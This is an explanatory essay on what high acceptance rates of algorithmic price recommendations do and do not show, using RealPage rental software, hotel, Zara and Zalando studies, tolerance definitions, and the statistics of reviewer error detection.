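# What high acceptance rates of algorithmic price recommendations do and do not show

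## What are the two readings of a high acceptance rate?

Many landlords, hotels and retailers use software that recommends prices. The software estimates how demand for a flat, a hotel room or a coat responds to its price, and uses that estimate to recommend a price that a person or firm may adopt, change or ignore. When a person decides to set a different price, that is an override. The acceptance rate is the share of recommendations that count as followed, given a stated set of cases and a stated tolerance for how close the final price must be to the recommended one.

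A high acceptance rate can be read as a sign that nobody is checking the software (the rubber-stamp reading) or that the software is good and people have noticed (the good-model reading). Some published rates are high. For example, in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) found that when hotel managers changed a room price, they copied the recommended one about 84 percent of the time. This figure excludes the many days on which they changed nothing.

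### One recommendation through a working day

The amended complaint of the United States against RealPage, published in the Federal Register (2025), describes the routine in unusual detail. RealPage is an American company whose programs AIRM and YieldStar recommend apartment rents. The complaint consists of a plaintiff's allegations, meant to show that landlords aligned their rents through shared data, and the Justice Department has since announced a proposed settlement with the company. It is still useful here because it follows a rent from the overnight forecast until it reaches the manager.

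AIRM forecasts overnight how many flats in a building will fall vacant and how many lease applications will come in. For each floor plan (a group of similar flats, such as all the one-bedrooms), the program compares actual leasing with its forecast. It recommends changing the rent if the two are out of balance, and may also do so because competitors' rents have moved. To set the size of the change, it estimates how many leases the building would gain or lose at each possible rent, then calculates how far the rent can rise while still bringing in the target number of leases.

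In the morning, the landlord's property manager reviews the result. She can accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's rent, or set her own. She can accept many recommendations at once, but she must write a business reason for each one she declines, and keeping the previous day's rent counts as declining. A pricing advisor, usually from RealPage, reviews her choices and takes disagreements to her regional manager.

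A landlord can also skip the morning decision by using automatic acceptance, which puts recommendations within set limits into effect without anyone approving them. The default limits in AIRM and YieldStar were daily changes of 3 percent and weekly changes of 8 percent. According to Bisnow's *RealPage Strikes Landmark Deal With Federal Government To Settle Antitrust Claims*, the settlement removes automatic acceptance unless the customer has set the limits manually.

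Keeping yesterday's price is the easiest option to overlook, because a price can stay the same whether or not a manager decided to keep it. Garcia and colleagues studied nine hotels, most of them at resorts, whose managers decide each day whether to open the pricing system. If a manager doesn't open it, the old price remains in effect. The recommendation for a given room and arrival date changed about once a week, while the managers changed the actual price about once every 35 days.

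Even a manager who acts makes more than one choice. *Sales Force Behavior, Pricing Information, and Pricing Decisions* studied salespeople at a grocery distributor who could see price recommendations. It found that a two-stage model, in which they first decide whether to change a price and then by how much, explained their behaviour well.

### Why firms keep a person, and what the person costs

The usual reason is private information, meaning facts relevant to the price that the person has and the model lacks. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) gives this as the reason most firms still let managers override their decision tools. Garcia and colleagues give the example of a hotel whose chef is on leave. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (2024), Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe category managers at Zalando, the European online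 fashion retailer, who may handle only men's outdoor sportswear and who notice a style fading before it is visible in the sales data.

Firms also want protection against a model that fails. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) describes two failures of unsupervised pricing. In one, a textbook reached $23 million because algorithms were tracking one another's prices. In the other, thousands of products went on sale for a penny, which cost some small vendors up to £100,000. Almost anyone who saw those prices would have stopped them. Some of this protection can be automated, though. Zalando's algorithm limits how far a price can move in a week, which would catch a sudden absurd price but not a slow drift.

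When a price or any other decision does harm, customers, courts and superiors want somebody to answer for it. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, suspects that this is sometimes the main reason for keeping a person involved. He argues that the driver of a partly self-driving car is there to reassure the public and carry the liability, since a driver who has stopped steering needs around 10 seconds to regain even basic control. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, are more hopeful about what people can add, such as awareness of context and the ability to spot outliers, but they also insist that the person's input must be more than a formality.

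But human review also has a downside, and much of it is delay. Garcia and colleagues estimated the losses from slow price updates at the hotels they studied. Compared with never changing a price, the managers' decisions reduced the expected loss from mispricing by only 1 to 2 percent. Full delegation to the algorithm would have reduced it by 4 to 36 percent, depending on the hotel, and about four-fifths of the gain would have come from changing prices more often. These estimates come from simulations with an economic model fitted to the hotels' data, and no hotel actually let the algorithm set its prices, so the exact sizes deserve some caution. The model also implies that the managers had access to very precise information of their own but rarely used it, because they did not have the time.

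Managers also bring habits to pricing. At Zara, the fashion chain, managers had long priced clearance sales to get rid of stock. In 2008 the company adopted software that maximised revenue instead, which can mean leaving some stock unsold. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that managers kept pricing to clear stock, and were more likely to depart from the recommendation the longer the remaining stock would take to sell. Zalando's category managers habitually propose the same discount for a product in every country, although demand differs between countries and the algorithm can price for each.

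### The case for each reading

On the rubber-stamp reading, a high acceptance rate means that the reviewer is not deciding anything. A firm has a reviewer because she may know that a chef is on leave, a street is closed for roadworks or a data feed has broken, and if she uses that knowledge, she will sometimes set a different price from the one recommended. If she almost never does so over thousands of prices, her knowledge is probably not affecting them, and the firm is paying for a safeguard it does not have. Wagner calls this arrangement "quasi-automation", in which a human is included in an otherwise fully automated system as a basic rubber-stamping mechanism.

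Wagner gives the example of border searches. Software scores airline passengers on how likely they are to belong to some criminal group, and a police officer is formally free to ignore the score. But a border guard in the European Union has on average 12 seconds to judge a traveller, and Wagner thinks it highly unlikely that an officer would ignore one of the system's leads. This second claim rests partly on conversations with people who know the field, so it is weaker evidence than a record of what officers did. Still, the formal freedom to ignore a score means little if officers have no time to use it, and the same could be true for a manager with several hundred rents to approve before half past nine.

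The good-model reading starts from why a firm buys the software: it expects the recommendations to beat its managers' own prices. If they do, a manager who often disagrees is making prices worse, and the firm should worry about a low acceptance rate. Zara is the best-known case. In a pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8 percent, but many managers overrode it after the wider introduction. IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) reports that those who deviated more often earned less revenue. This doesn't show that deviating reduced revenue, because managers may deviate most where sales are already going badly. The pilot is better evidence, though it tested the software as managers used it, not a rule of accepting every price.

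Frequent disagreement doesn't show that a reviewer is good at the job either. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes an example from stocking rather than pricing, in which managers at a spare parts retailer overrode about 48 percent of the software's recommendations. They were not rubber-stamping, but they made the right decision only 53 percent of the time, counting both the overrides and the recommendations they left alone.

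Each reading depends on an assumption that the acceptance rate does not establish. The rubber-stamp reading assumes that some recommendations should have been rejected. If the chef was at work and the data feed was sound, it was correct not to object. The good-model reading assumes that the model is good, which is often what people who hold this reading are trying to prove with the acceptance rate.

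### What the person would do if the model were wrong

Rubber-stamping means approving recommendations without a check that could have led to rejection. A manager who opens a screen and clicks a button is rubber-stamping if they would have clicked it whatever the price was. Some writers use the term more loosely. Garcia and colleagues apply it to a hotel manager who copies the recommended price exactly, though they note that copying still takes some attention. In the stricter sense, a manager who copies a price after looking at it and judging it sensible has not rubber-stamped it.

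Trust in a model is warranted when the model is reliable for the task and the user would stop relying on it if it failed. The idea comes from Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They call a model trustworthy when it can keep to a "contract", a stated behaviour that the user expects of it, and they call trust warranted when that ability causes the trust. Making the model worse would therefore, at least in principle, reduce warranted trust. If a manager trusts a pricing tool because its screens look polished, making its forecasts worse would not change her trust, so her trust is unwarranted even if the forecasts are excellent. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) similarly separates trust, an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, a property of the system, and warns that people often trust models that do not deserve it.

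Suppose two property managers have each accepted every rent recommendation for 200 mornings, and the model was right each time. One night a fault makes the software treat an almost full building as half empty, and in the morning it recommends cutting all rents by 30 percent. One manager approves the cut, but the other doesn't, because she knows the building is full. Until that morning their records were identical, and tenants paid the same rents under either manager. Nobody could have told from those records which manager would catch a bad recommendation, because neither had yet received one.

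This is also why Jacovi and colleagues hold that observing that a user trusts a model isn't enough to tell whether the trust is warranted. They propose measuring the trust, changing the model's real quality (by handicapping it, for instance), and measuring the trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

Reviewers may accept nearly everything for reasons other than rubber-stamping or warranted trust. A manager may examine each price in good faith but lack the skill to spot a bad one. Another may see that a price is wrong but accept it to avoid writing the justification and arguing with the advisor. Both leave the same record of acceptances as the two property managers.

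### Checking each price or checking the model

The checking described so far is case-level, in which someone compares one recommendation with what they know about that flat or coat. System-level checking tests whether the model as a whole is fit for the task. A firm can run the model on past seasons, closely inspect a sample of current recommendations, or compare forecasts with later sales.

A hotel manager might test the software on last year's bookings before she adopts it, inspect 20 of its prices every Friday, and resolve to switch it off if the sample is bad. Between Fridays she accepts every price without looking at it, so her acceptance rate is close to 100 percent. Her trust can still be warranted, because the Friday check could lead her to reject the software as a whole. The daily click adds nothing, and she could just as well turn on automatic acceptance.

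The value of such a check depends on its design. According to Jacovi and colleagues, the test data must be accurate and resemble the cases the model will later be used on, conditions must not change too much between the test and that later use, and the measure of success must match what the user wants from the model. For example, a test on last summer's bookings may reveal little about a winter with a new competitor nearby, and a test that scores revenue may miss a problem with occupancy.

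Even a sound system-level check is slow, so a freak price on Tuesday can cause harm before Friday's sample. The check also cannot add private information about a single case, such as the information about the chef, which a model can lack even if it is right on average. Some companies therefore divide the decisions between software and people. Garcia and colleagues mention pricing services that apply a change automatically if it falls within a target range and ask for human approval if it falls outside.

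Zalando's category managers also propose discounts themselves, and pricing managers approve these in batches that can contain thousands of products. The pricing managers look only at whether the overall level of discount suits the country's business constraints. Because they can reject a batch, their approval is a real check on the overall level, but not on the price of any individual product.

### Agreement and influence

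An accepted recommendation may not have changed the manager's decision. Suppose a flat rents for $2,000, the software recommends $2,050, and the manager accepts. This is agreement if she would have chosen $2,050 without the software, and influence if she would have left the rent at $2,000. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca acknowledge that their Zara data cannot separate the two. The data include the recommended price and the price the manager confirmed, but not the price the manager had in mind before seeing the recommendation.

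A high acceptance rate alone does not establish either reading. If managers accept recommendations without scrutiny, the software is in effect setting the prices, and its influence is large wherever its recommendations differ from what they would have charged. If managers mostly accept because they already agree, their judgment is intact, but the software is not improving prices much, and the firm mainly saves time. A vendor who cites acceptance as evidence of better prices also needs to show that the recommendations changed what managers charged and that those changes were improvements.

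Recommendations can also influence prices that count as overrides. When the hotel managers entered their own prices, a recommended change of 1 percent went with an actual change of about 0.72 percent in the same direction. Some of that is probably agreement, since the managers and the algorithm were responding to the same market, but managers who started from the recommended price and adjusted it would produce the same pattern. In its complaint against RealPage, the government alleges that the software uses data on competitors' supply to adjust the rents of individual flats after the manager has entered a price for the floor plan. If so, a landlord who overrode every recommendation would still charge rents that the software had influenced.

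## Where do the figures of 80 to 95 percent come from, and what do they count?

The range of 80 to 95 percent comes from RealPage's *Frequently Asked Questions about Revenue Management Software* (October 2022), which gives it as the approximate share of pricing decisions on which landlords commonly follow the company's software. RealPage offered no data and did not explain how close a price must be to the recommended one to count as following it. Most of the other figures are near 90 percent and come from former employees or from people suing the company. Under RealPage's internal definition of acceptance, the rate is 40 to 50 percent.

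### Who gave which figure

In October 2022 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that landlords adopt as many as 90 percent of RealPage's recommendations, based on the recollections of former RealPage employees. One former executive, Ryan Kimura, told the reporters that property staff typically pushed back on about 10 to 20 percent of recommendations. "As many as 90 percent" is an upper limit, so the average could be much lower. When a property manager pushes back, a pricing advisor can take the disagreement to the property manager's regional manager, so landlords may have ended up charging the recommended rent in some of Kimura's 10 to 20 percent.

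Some retellings dropped these details. *Does Price Optimization Hike Rents?* turned the upper limit into "around 90 percent". Commercial Observer's *Rent-Setting Algorithms Could Exacerbate Rising Rents* (2022) gave the 10 to 20 percent as a share of property managers, but Kimura had been talking about a share of recommendations. The article's version would mean that the other 80 to 90 percent of managers accept every recommendation. Kimura said that staff at a property with 100 percent acceptance "basically have a blindfold on and are pushing a button". On his own figures, every manager could be rejecting one recommendation in ten.

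The lawsuits began in the same month. In a class action of 18 October 2022, published by the law firm Lieff Cabraser as *RealPage Complaint Filed* (2022), renters alleged that landlords had agreed to follow the recommendations and expected their competitors to do the same. RealPage strongly denied the allegations (Anderson 2022). Acceptance rates matter to such a case because landlords who mostly ignore the software can hardly be using it to coordinate rents. In 2023 Brian Schwalb, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., who was trying to win such a case, alleged that landlords charged the recommended rents more than 90 percent of the time, according to the trade publication Multifamily Dive.

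Hotels and casino hotels faced similar class actions, including some over software from Cendyn. Boisseau (2025) reported in *Data debate* that judges dismissed two of the hospitality cases in autumn 2024. Because these two cases ended before trial, neither tested how often hotels followed the software.

In a June 2024 press statement replying to its critics, RealPage (2024) wrote that customers accept recommendations at widely varying rates, "far lower than has been falsely alleged". The statement gave no number, but a six-page booklet from the same month did. Slashdot's *Accused of Using Algorithms To Fix Rental Prices, RealPage Goes on Offensive*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, reports RealPage's claim in the booklet that landlords accept fewer than half of the recommendations for new leases. Multifamily Dive adds that this figure covers AIRM and YieldStar, so it leaves out the company's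 third pricing program, Lease Rent Options.

RealPage gave a range of 80 to 95 percent in 2022 and a figure under 50 percent in 2024. By 2024 it was defending itself against dozens of lawsuits and had a strong reason to prefer a low number. Its interests in 2022 were more mixed, because it could cite a high rate as evidence that customers valued the product and a rate below 100 percent as evidence that they made their own decisions. RealPage stressed the second point, writing that it strongly advises customers that agreeing with the model every time may be a sign of ineffective use. The government quotes internal training material that aimed instead to build enough trust that clients would let automatic acceptance run with very wide limits, "AKA--accept all recommendations".

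### RealPage's own definition

That quotation comes from the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), the notice that reprints the amended complaint of January 2025. The complaint also includes RealPage's definition of acceptance, which is missing from the public claims. RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted when the final floor-plan price is within 1 percent of the recommended one. By this definition, landlords across the country accepted an average of 40 to 50 percent of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023.

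The government then widened the tolerance. Nearly 60 percent of final floor-plan prices were within 2.5 percent of the recommendation, and more than 85 percent were within 5 percent. For a recommended rent of $2,000, tolerances of 1, 2.5 and 5 percent are $20, $50 and $100 in either direction.

The figure of 40 to 50 percent is the best supported of those in circulation, because the government reported it even though it doesn't help its case, and RealPage published much the same number in its own defence. The figures for the wider tolerances come from the government alone, and the complaint does not repeat which years they cover or whether they include lease renewals. No trial has tested any of these figures. RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department requires no admission of wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025), and a federal court has since approved settlements with renters (Strupp, 2026,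 *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

The tolerance may also explain why RealPage published figures of both 80 to 95 percent and 40 to 50 percent. Both could describe the same behaviour if RealPage counted landlords as "following" the software when their prices were within about 5 percent of its recommendations. This is a guess, since RealPage never stated the tolerance behind its 2022 range. It may also have counted renewals or its third program.

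An average over six and a half years also hides changes within the period. At a meeting with landlords in May 2021, a RealPage employee said that acceptance had "grown 11%" in six months and was back to roughly its level before the pandemic. The employee could have meant 11 percentage points or growth of 11 percent. If acceptance had started at 40 percent, it would have risen to 51 percent in the first case and about 44 percent in the second.

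### What the tolerance does to the count

According to the complaint, one RealPage employee thought that the spread, the gap between the recommended floor-plan price and the final one, was a better measure of how far landlords had adopted the model. If the software recommends $2,000, RealPage counts a final price of $1,981 as an acceptance, but counts both $1,979 and $1,700 as rejections. The spreads for these three prices are $19, $21 and $300, so the spread can show managers moving closer to the recommendations even if the number of rejections stays the same. An average of the spread should ignore whether each price is above or below the recommendation, since otherwise a price $100 above and another $100 below would cancel out.

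Widening the tolerance is a cruder way to count near misses as acceptances, and it also counts deliberate corrections. RealPage lists road construction among the things a landlord may know about but the model may not include. Suppose the software recommends $2,000 for a one-bedroom flat, and the manager sets $1,920 because workers are digging up the street outside. She has used private information, and the tenant will pay $960 less over a year. Her price is 4 percent below the recommendation, so a 5 percent tolerance counts it as an acceptance, and her acceptance rate would be 100 percent even if she corrected every recommendation by this much.

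The government describes the wider tolerance as a way to include "partial acceptances", where a landlord moves part of the way towards the recommendation. Some of these prices probably are partial acceptances, but others could be refusals, because the tolerance compares price levels and a typical daily change is small relative to the rent. If yesterday's rent was $2,000, the software recommends $2,080 and the manager keeps $2,000, she has rejected the entire increase, but her price is still within 4 percent of the recommendation.

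Even the 1 percent tolerance has this problem. RealPage once explained to a landlord that competitors' data might lead to a $50 increase on a given day instead of a $10 one. A manager who ignores a $10 increase on a $2,000 rent is half a percent away from the recommendation, which meets RealPage's definition of acceptance. To learn how much the software influenced rents, one would need to know how often the previous day's rent was already within 1 percent of the recommendation. The complaint does not give that number, so its figure of more than 85 percent is weaker evidence of influence than it first appears.

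### Other choices that move the figure

The complaint also gives reasons why RealPage's measure might understate the software's influence. One is that the company measures acceptance on the floor plan, before the software adjusts the rent of individual flats for features such as a good view, for how long the flat has been empty, and for how many leases will end at the same time. This last adjustment can only raise the rent. Some landlords also negotiate, so the signed rent can be lower than the rent listed on the website. The acceptance rate could therefore differ depending on whether the recommendation is compared with the floor-plan price, the listed rent or the signed rent.

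Another reason is that a daily count misses what happens over several days. Nicole Lott, who managed a building near Dallas, told ProPublica that she and her colleagues challenged the steep increases YieldStar recommended, and that the landlord then raised rents more gradually. Suppose a flat rents for $2,000 and the software recommends $2,100 every day from Monday to Friday. The manager thinks this increase is too abrupt and instead raises the rent by $20 a day.

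From Monday to Wednesday her price is more than 1 percent below the recommendation, so these days count as three rejections under RealPage's definition. On Thursday she raises it to $2,080, which is within 1 percent, and on Friday to $2,100. Her acceptance rate for the week is 40 percent, even though she has raised the rent by the full amount the software recommended.

An acceptance rate depends as much on which recommendations are counted as on how acceptance is defined. RealPage's software can recommend a rise, a cut or no change. If it recommends no change and the manager does nothing, that counts as an acceptance in a rate that covers all recommendations. In a quiet market, this could happen for most floor plans on most days. Garcia and colleagues' figure of 84 percent covers only actual price changes, which avoids this problem but leaves out every recommendation that the hotel managers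 ignored.

Automatic acceptance can distort the count in both directions. RealPage offers a partial version, which moves the rent as far towards the recommendation as the landlord's limit allows. Suppose the software recommends raising a $2,000 rent by 5 percent, to $2,100. With a daily limit of 4 percent, the program sets $2,080, which is within 1 percent of the recommendation and so counts as an acceptance. With a limit of 3 percent, it sets $2,060, which is almost 2 percent short and counts as a rejection. Nobody looks at the price in either case. Even when a landlord has turned the feature on, it may not be accepting any price changes, because the government alleges that RealPage trained its advisors to get reluctant landlords to switch it on with limits of zero, which block all automatic changes.

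Finally, the acceptance rate depends on how much weight each recommendation gets. In a building with 80 studios at $1,500 a month and two penthouses at $15,000, a manager might accept the recommendation for the studios and override the one for the penthouses. She would have accepted one of two floor-plan recommendations, or 50 percent. Weighted by the number of flats, the rate would be 98 percent, and weighted by rent it would be 80 percent. National averages also depend on the weights, because a landlord with one building might count as much as a landlord with hundreds. The complaint gives an average "across all landlords" without explaining the weights.

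### One thousand recommendations, counted three ways

An invented example shows how much these choices can change the rate. A landlord receives 1,000 floor-plan recommendations in a month, and the rent the day before each one was $2,000. Automatic acceptance is on, with a daily limit of 3 percent and no partial acceptance, so larger changes go to the property manager.

| Number | Recommended rent | Final rent | What happened | Gap from recommendation |
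|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 200 | $2,000 | $2,000 | The software recommended no change | 0% |
| 150 | $2,060 | $2,060 | The program accepted the rise automatically | 0% |
| 100 | $2,080 | $2,080 | The manager accepted the rise | 0% |
| 150 | $2,100 | $2,060 | The manager allowed part of the rise | 1.9% |
| 300 | $2,080 | $2,000 | The manager refused the rise | 3.8% |
| 100 | $1,880 | $2,000 | The manager refused the cut | 6.4% |

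Under RealPage's definition, a recommendation counts as accepted if the final price is within 1 percent of it. The first three rows qualify, so the acceptance rate is 450 out of 1,000, or 45 percent.

With a tolerance of 5 percent, the next two rows also count as acceptances, and the rate rises to 90 percent. In a third of these 900 "acceptances", the manager looked at a recommended price increase and refused it.

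The third definition counts only recommended changes that reached the manager, and measures how often she entered the recommended price. This leaves out the 200 recommendations of no change and the 150 automatic acceptances. She accepted 100 of the remaining 650, or about 15 percent.

A vendor could truthfully report that the landlord follows 90 percent of its recommendations, even though the manager turns down or reduces most of the changes she sees. The example also resembles the government's figures, since 45 percent of the prices are within 1 percent of the recommendation, 60 percent within 2.5 percent and 90 percent within 5 percent. Many other sets of decisions would give the same three numbers, including some with hardly any refusals. The published figures therefore don't show how often RealPage's customers accepted a recommendation, moved towards it or kept the old rent.

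### What to ask before using a reported rate

A reader who comes across an acceptance rate should try to find out:

- Who did the counting, from which records, and whether they had a reason to want a high or a low figure.
- Which software, customers and dates the figure covers, and whether it includes renewals as well as new leases.
- Which price they compared with the recommendation, and how close the two had to be.
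- Whether they included recommendations of no change, prices that nobody touched and automatic acceptances.
- How they weighted the cases, and how much the rate varies between customers.
- How often yesterday's price would have counted as an acceptance.

A firm can answer most of these questions by sharing its price log. For each recommendation, the log should give the date, the previous, recommended and final prices, and whether a person or the program set the final price. With the log, the number of flats and their rents, a reader could calculate the rate under any of these definitions.

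## Can the rate alone tell a careful reviewer from an inattentive one?

Even an exact acceptance rate doesn't show how many bad recommendations a manager stopped. Suppose a landlord shares its complete price log, and everyone agrees on which recommendations to count and how close a price has to be to count as accepted. Two managers can still have the same rate when one catches most of the software's errors and the other catches almost none.

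### How errors and overrides produce the rate

The acceptance rate, A, depends on three quantities:

- e, the share of recommendations that are wrong
- d, the detection rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides
- f, the false override rate, which is the share of sound recommendations that the reviewer overrides

Sound recommendations make up 1 − e of the total, and the reviewer accepts a share 1 − f of them. She also accepts the wrong ones that she misses, which are a share 1 − d of e. Adding these gives:

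A = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − d)

Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. A careful manager overrides 80 percent of the wrong ones (40) and 2 percent of the 950 sound ones (19). She accepts the other 941, so her acceptance rate is 94.1 percent.

A second manager also overrides 59 recommendations, but picks them without looking at the prices. On average he overrides 5.9 percent of the wrong recommendations and 5.9 percent of the sound ones.

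| Per 1,000 recommendations | Careful manager | Random manager |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accepted | 941 | 941 |
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 40 | 3 |
| Errors passed | 10 | 47 |
| Sound recommendations overridden | 19 | 56 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 68% | 5% |

A manager could have a reason to reject prices at random. RealPage discouraged customers from accepting every price, so a manager who wanted to look diligent could reject about one in seventeen and have the same acceptance rate as his careful colleague.

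Reviewers can also catch few errors without being lazy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes contained hidden defects. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often very confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it. This was a small experiment on code, not prices, but a manager could fail in the same way by checking every rent against last month's when the fault is in the vacancy forecast.

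*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. The person may miss cues because the interface presents them badly or too briefly, or because they lack attention, motivation or training. All of these lower d, and we can't tell them apart from the acceptance rate alone.

### The same rate, but different cases

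*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow a model from how well they choose when to follow it. It compares each person with an ideal decision-maker who accepts the same share of the model's recommendations but always picks the ones where the model has the greatest advantage over the person. The "discrimination loss" is how much worse the person does than this ideal. The "reliance loss" is how much better the ideal decision-maker could have done by accepting a different share.

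They applied this to an earlier experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions from an American law school admission test with advice from an AI. The participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. A firm that responded by pushing its staff to accept fewer recommendations would have been addressing the smaller problem.

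Guo and colleagues also measure reliance only in cases where the person and the AI would have chosen differently. By this measure, the same acceptance rate can reflect very different levels of reliance. Suppose the careful manager accepted 941 of the 1,000 recommendations. If she would have set the recommended price anyway in 900 cases, she followed the software in 41 of the 100 cases where they disagreed. If she would have set the same price in only 100 cases, she followed it in 841 of 900 disagreements, or 93 percent. Telling these two situations apart requires knowing the price she had in mind beforehand, which is missing from the Zara data and from ordinary price logs.

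### Why one number can't fix three unknowns

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. An override is like a positive test result, a wrong recommendation is like an infected patient, and the detection rate is like the test's sensitivity. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, note that the formula for this estimate has three unknowns, while the share of positive results provides "only one piece of information".

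An acceptance rate of 94.1 percent therefore fits many situations besides the two in the table. The model might never be wrong, in which case all 59 overrides were mistakes. Or it might be wrong 30 percent of the time, with a manager who never overrides a sound recommendation but catches only about a fifth of the errors, so 241 wrong prices out of 1,000 would take effect.

Changes in the rate are no easier to interpret. Suppose 10 percent of recommendations are wrong and the careful manager accepts 90.2 percent of all recommendations. A year later she accepts 94.1 percent. The vendor may have halved the number of errors, or the model may have stayed the same while her detection rate fell from 80 to 41 percent. Better software or less attentive reviewers could likewise explain the growth in acceptance that the RealPage employee reported to landlords in 2021.

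If a reviewer overrides at random, the acceptance rate contains no information about the model. The random manager accepts 94.1 percent of recommendations whether 1 percent or 50 percent of them are wrong. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about medical tests. If a test is equally likely to come out positive for sick and healthy people, its results can't be used to estimate how many people are sick. Citing high acceptance as proof of a good model therefore only works if the reviewers can tell good recommendations from bad ones.

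If they can, and someone has measured how well, the formula can be turned around to estimate the share of wrong recommendations:

e = (1 − A − f) / (d − f)

For the careful manager this gives (0.059 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 5 percent, as it should. But the result is sensitive to small errors in f. If her false override rate were 4 percent instead of 2, the same acceptance rate would imply that only 2.5 percent of recommendations were wrong.

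A medical example shows how large this uncertainty can be. In a survey in East Africa, 5.3 percent of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. After correcting for the test's errors, Edwards and colleagues put the true figure at 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty arises because the study that validated the test included only 32 people without HIV, too few to estimate precisely how often the test gives a false positive. A firm estimating its manager's false override rate from 32 sound recommendations would have the same problem.

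Judging a reviewer by the share of her overrides that were right has a different weakness, because the share also depends on how often the model errs. Lewis and Torgerson describe a farm in the north-east of England, where bovine tuberculosis is rare. A blood test detects about 91 percent of infected cattle and gives a false alarm for 3.5 percent of healthy ones. If just under 1 percent of the herd is infected, an animal that tests positive has only a 20 percent chance of having the disease. Likewise, if only 1 percent of recommendations were wrong, the careful manager would override 8 wrong ones and about 20 sound ones. Most of her overrides would be mistakes, even though she is as good at the job as before.

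Comparing managers has a similar problem, because one who overrides more often may be better at spotting errors or merely quicker to object. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, developed a method for partly separating skill from preference in decisions such as radiologists' diagnoses, but it requires cases to be assigned more or less at random. Property managers usually look after their own buildings, so one manager may override more because the software recommends poor prices for her building.

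### What a high rate can rule out

The acceptance rate does limit how many errors the reviewer can have caught. To catch an error, she has to override the recommendation, so the errors caught can't outnumber the overrides. This means e × d can't exceed 1 − A, so the detection rate d can't exceed (1 − A) / e.

Suppose the acceptance rate is 95 percent, and a separate test of the model shows that 15 percent of its recommendations are wrong. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 150 are wrong and the reviewer overrode 50. Even if all 50 overrides were correct, the reviewer accepted 100 of the 150 wrong recommendations, or two-thirds. The real number is probably higher, since some of the overrides were likely mistaken.

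| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Highest possible detection rate at 95% acceptance |
|---:|---:|
| 2% | 100% |
| 5% | 100% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 15% | 33% |
| 30% | 17% |

A high acceptance rate therefore counts against the reviewer when there is independent evidence that the model is poor. If the model is good, the limit is too loose to matter. When the error rate e is 5 percent or below, a reviewer who accepts 95 percent of recommendations could have caught every error or none. If nobody has tested the model, e is unknown and the limit can't be calculated.

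The calculation also needs a strict count of overrides. With a wide tolerance, some corrections count as acceptances, so an acceptance rate of 95 percent, the upper end of RealPage's published range, doesn't show that landlords overrode at most 5 percent of recommendations.

A high acceptance rate also limits how much harm the reviewer can do by interfering. If she accepts 95 percent of 1,000 recommendations and 5 percent of them are wrong, she can't have overridden more than 50 of the 950 sound ones. This is some comfort to a firm mainly worried about managers spoiling good prices, as Zara was.

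### How wrong does a price have to be?

A recommended price can be slightly wrong, not just sound or wrong as assumed so far, and a slightly wrong price often costs very little.

Suppose a coat costs a shop $100 and demand has a constant elasticity of 3, meaning that a 1 percent higher price reduces sales by about 3 percent. The most profitable price is then $150. If the shop sells 100 coats at that price, it makes a profit of $5,000.

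| Price | Error | Coats sold | Profit | Share of profit lost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $120.00 | −20% | 195 | $3,906 | 21.9% |
| $142.50 | −5% | 117 | $4,957 | 0.9% |
| $150.00 | 0% | 100 | $5,000 | 0% |
| $157.50 | +5% | 86 | $4,967 | 0.7% |
| $180.00 | +20% | 58 | $4,630 | 7.4% |

Near the best price, a slightly higher price brings in more per coat but sells fewer coats, and these effects almost cancel out. With elasticity ε and a proportional price error δ, profit as a fraction of its maximum is (1 + εδ)(1 + δ)^−ε. For small errors, this means a loss of about:

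½ε(ε − 1)δ²

With an elasticity of 3 and an error of 5 percent, this comes to 0.75 percent. Because the error is squared, doubling it makes the loss about four times as large. With an elasticity of 5, the same 5 percent error would cause a loss of about 2.5 percent. The approximation becomes inaccurate for large errors, especially when the price is too low. With an elasticity of 3 and a price 20 percent below the best one, it gives a loss of 12 percent, but the true loss is almost 22 percent.

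This flatness around the best price also helps explain why crude pricing methods can work. *A Simple Rule for Pricing with Limited Knowledge of Demand* proposes that a firm launching a new product set its price as though the demand curve were a straight line, and finds that this can earn close to the best possible profit under many different demand curves. The rule assumes that the unit cost is known and constant and that the firm doesn't have to plan quantities in advance. Hotels and apartment buildings don't fit these conditions well because they have a fixed number of rooms or flats. Letting one cheaply today may mean turning away someone who would have paid more later, so the 0.75 percent figure for coats is not a good guide to rents.

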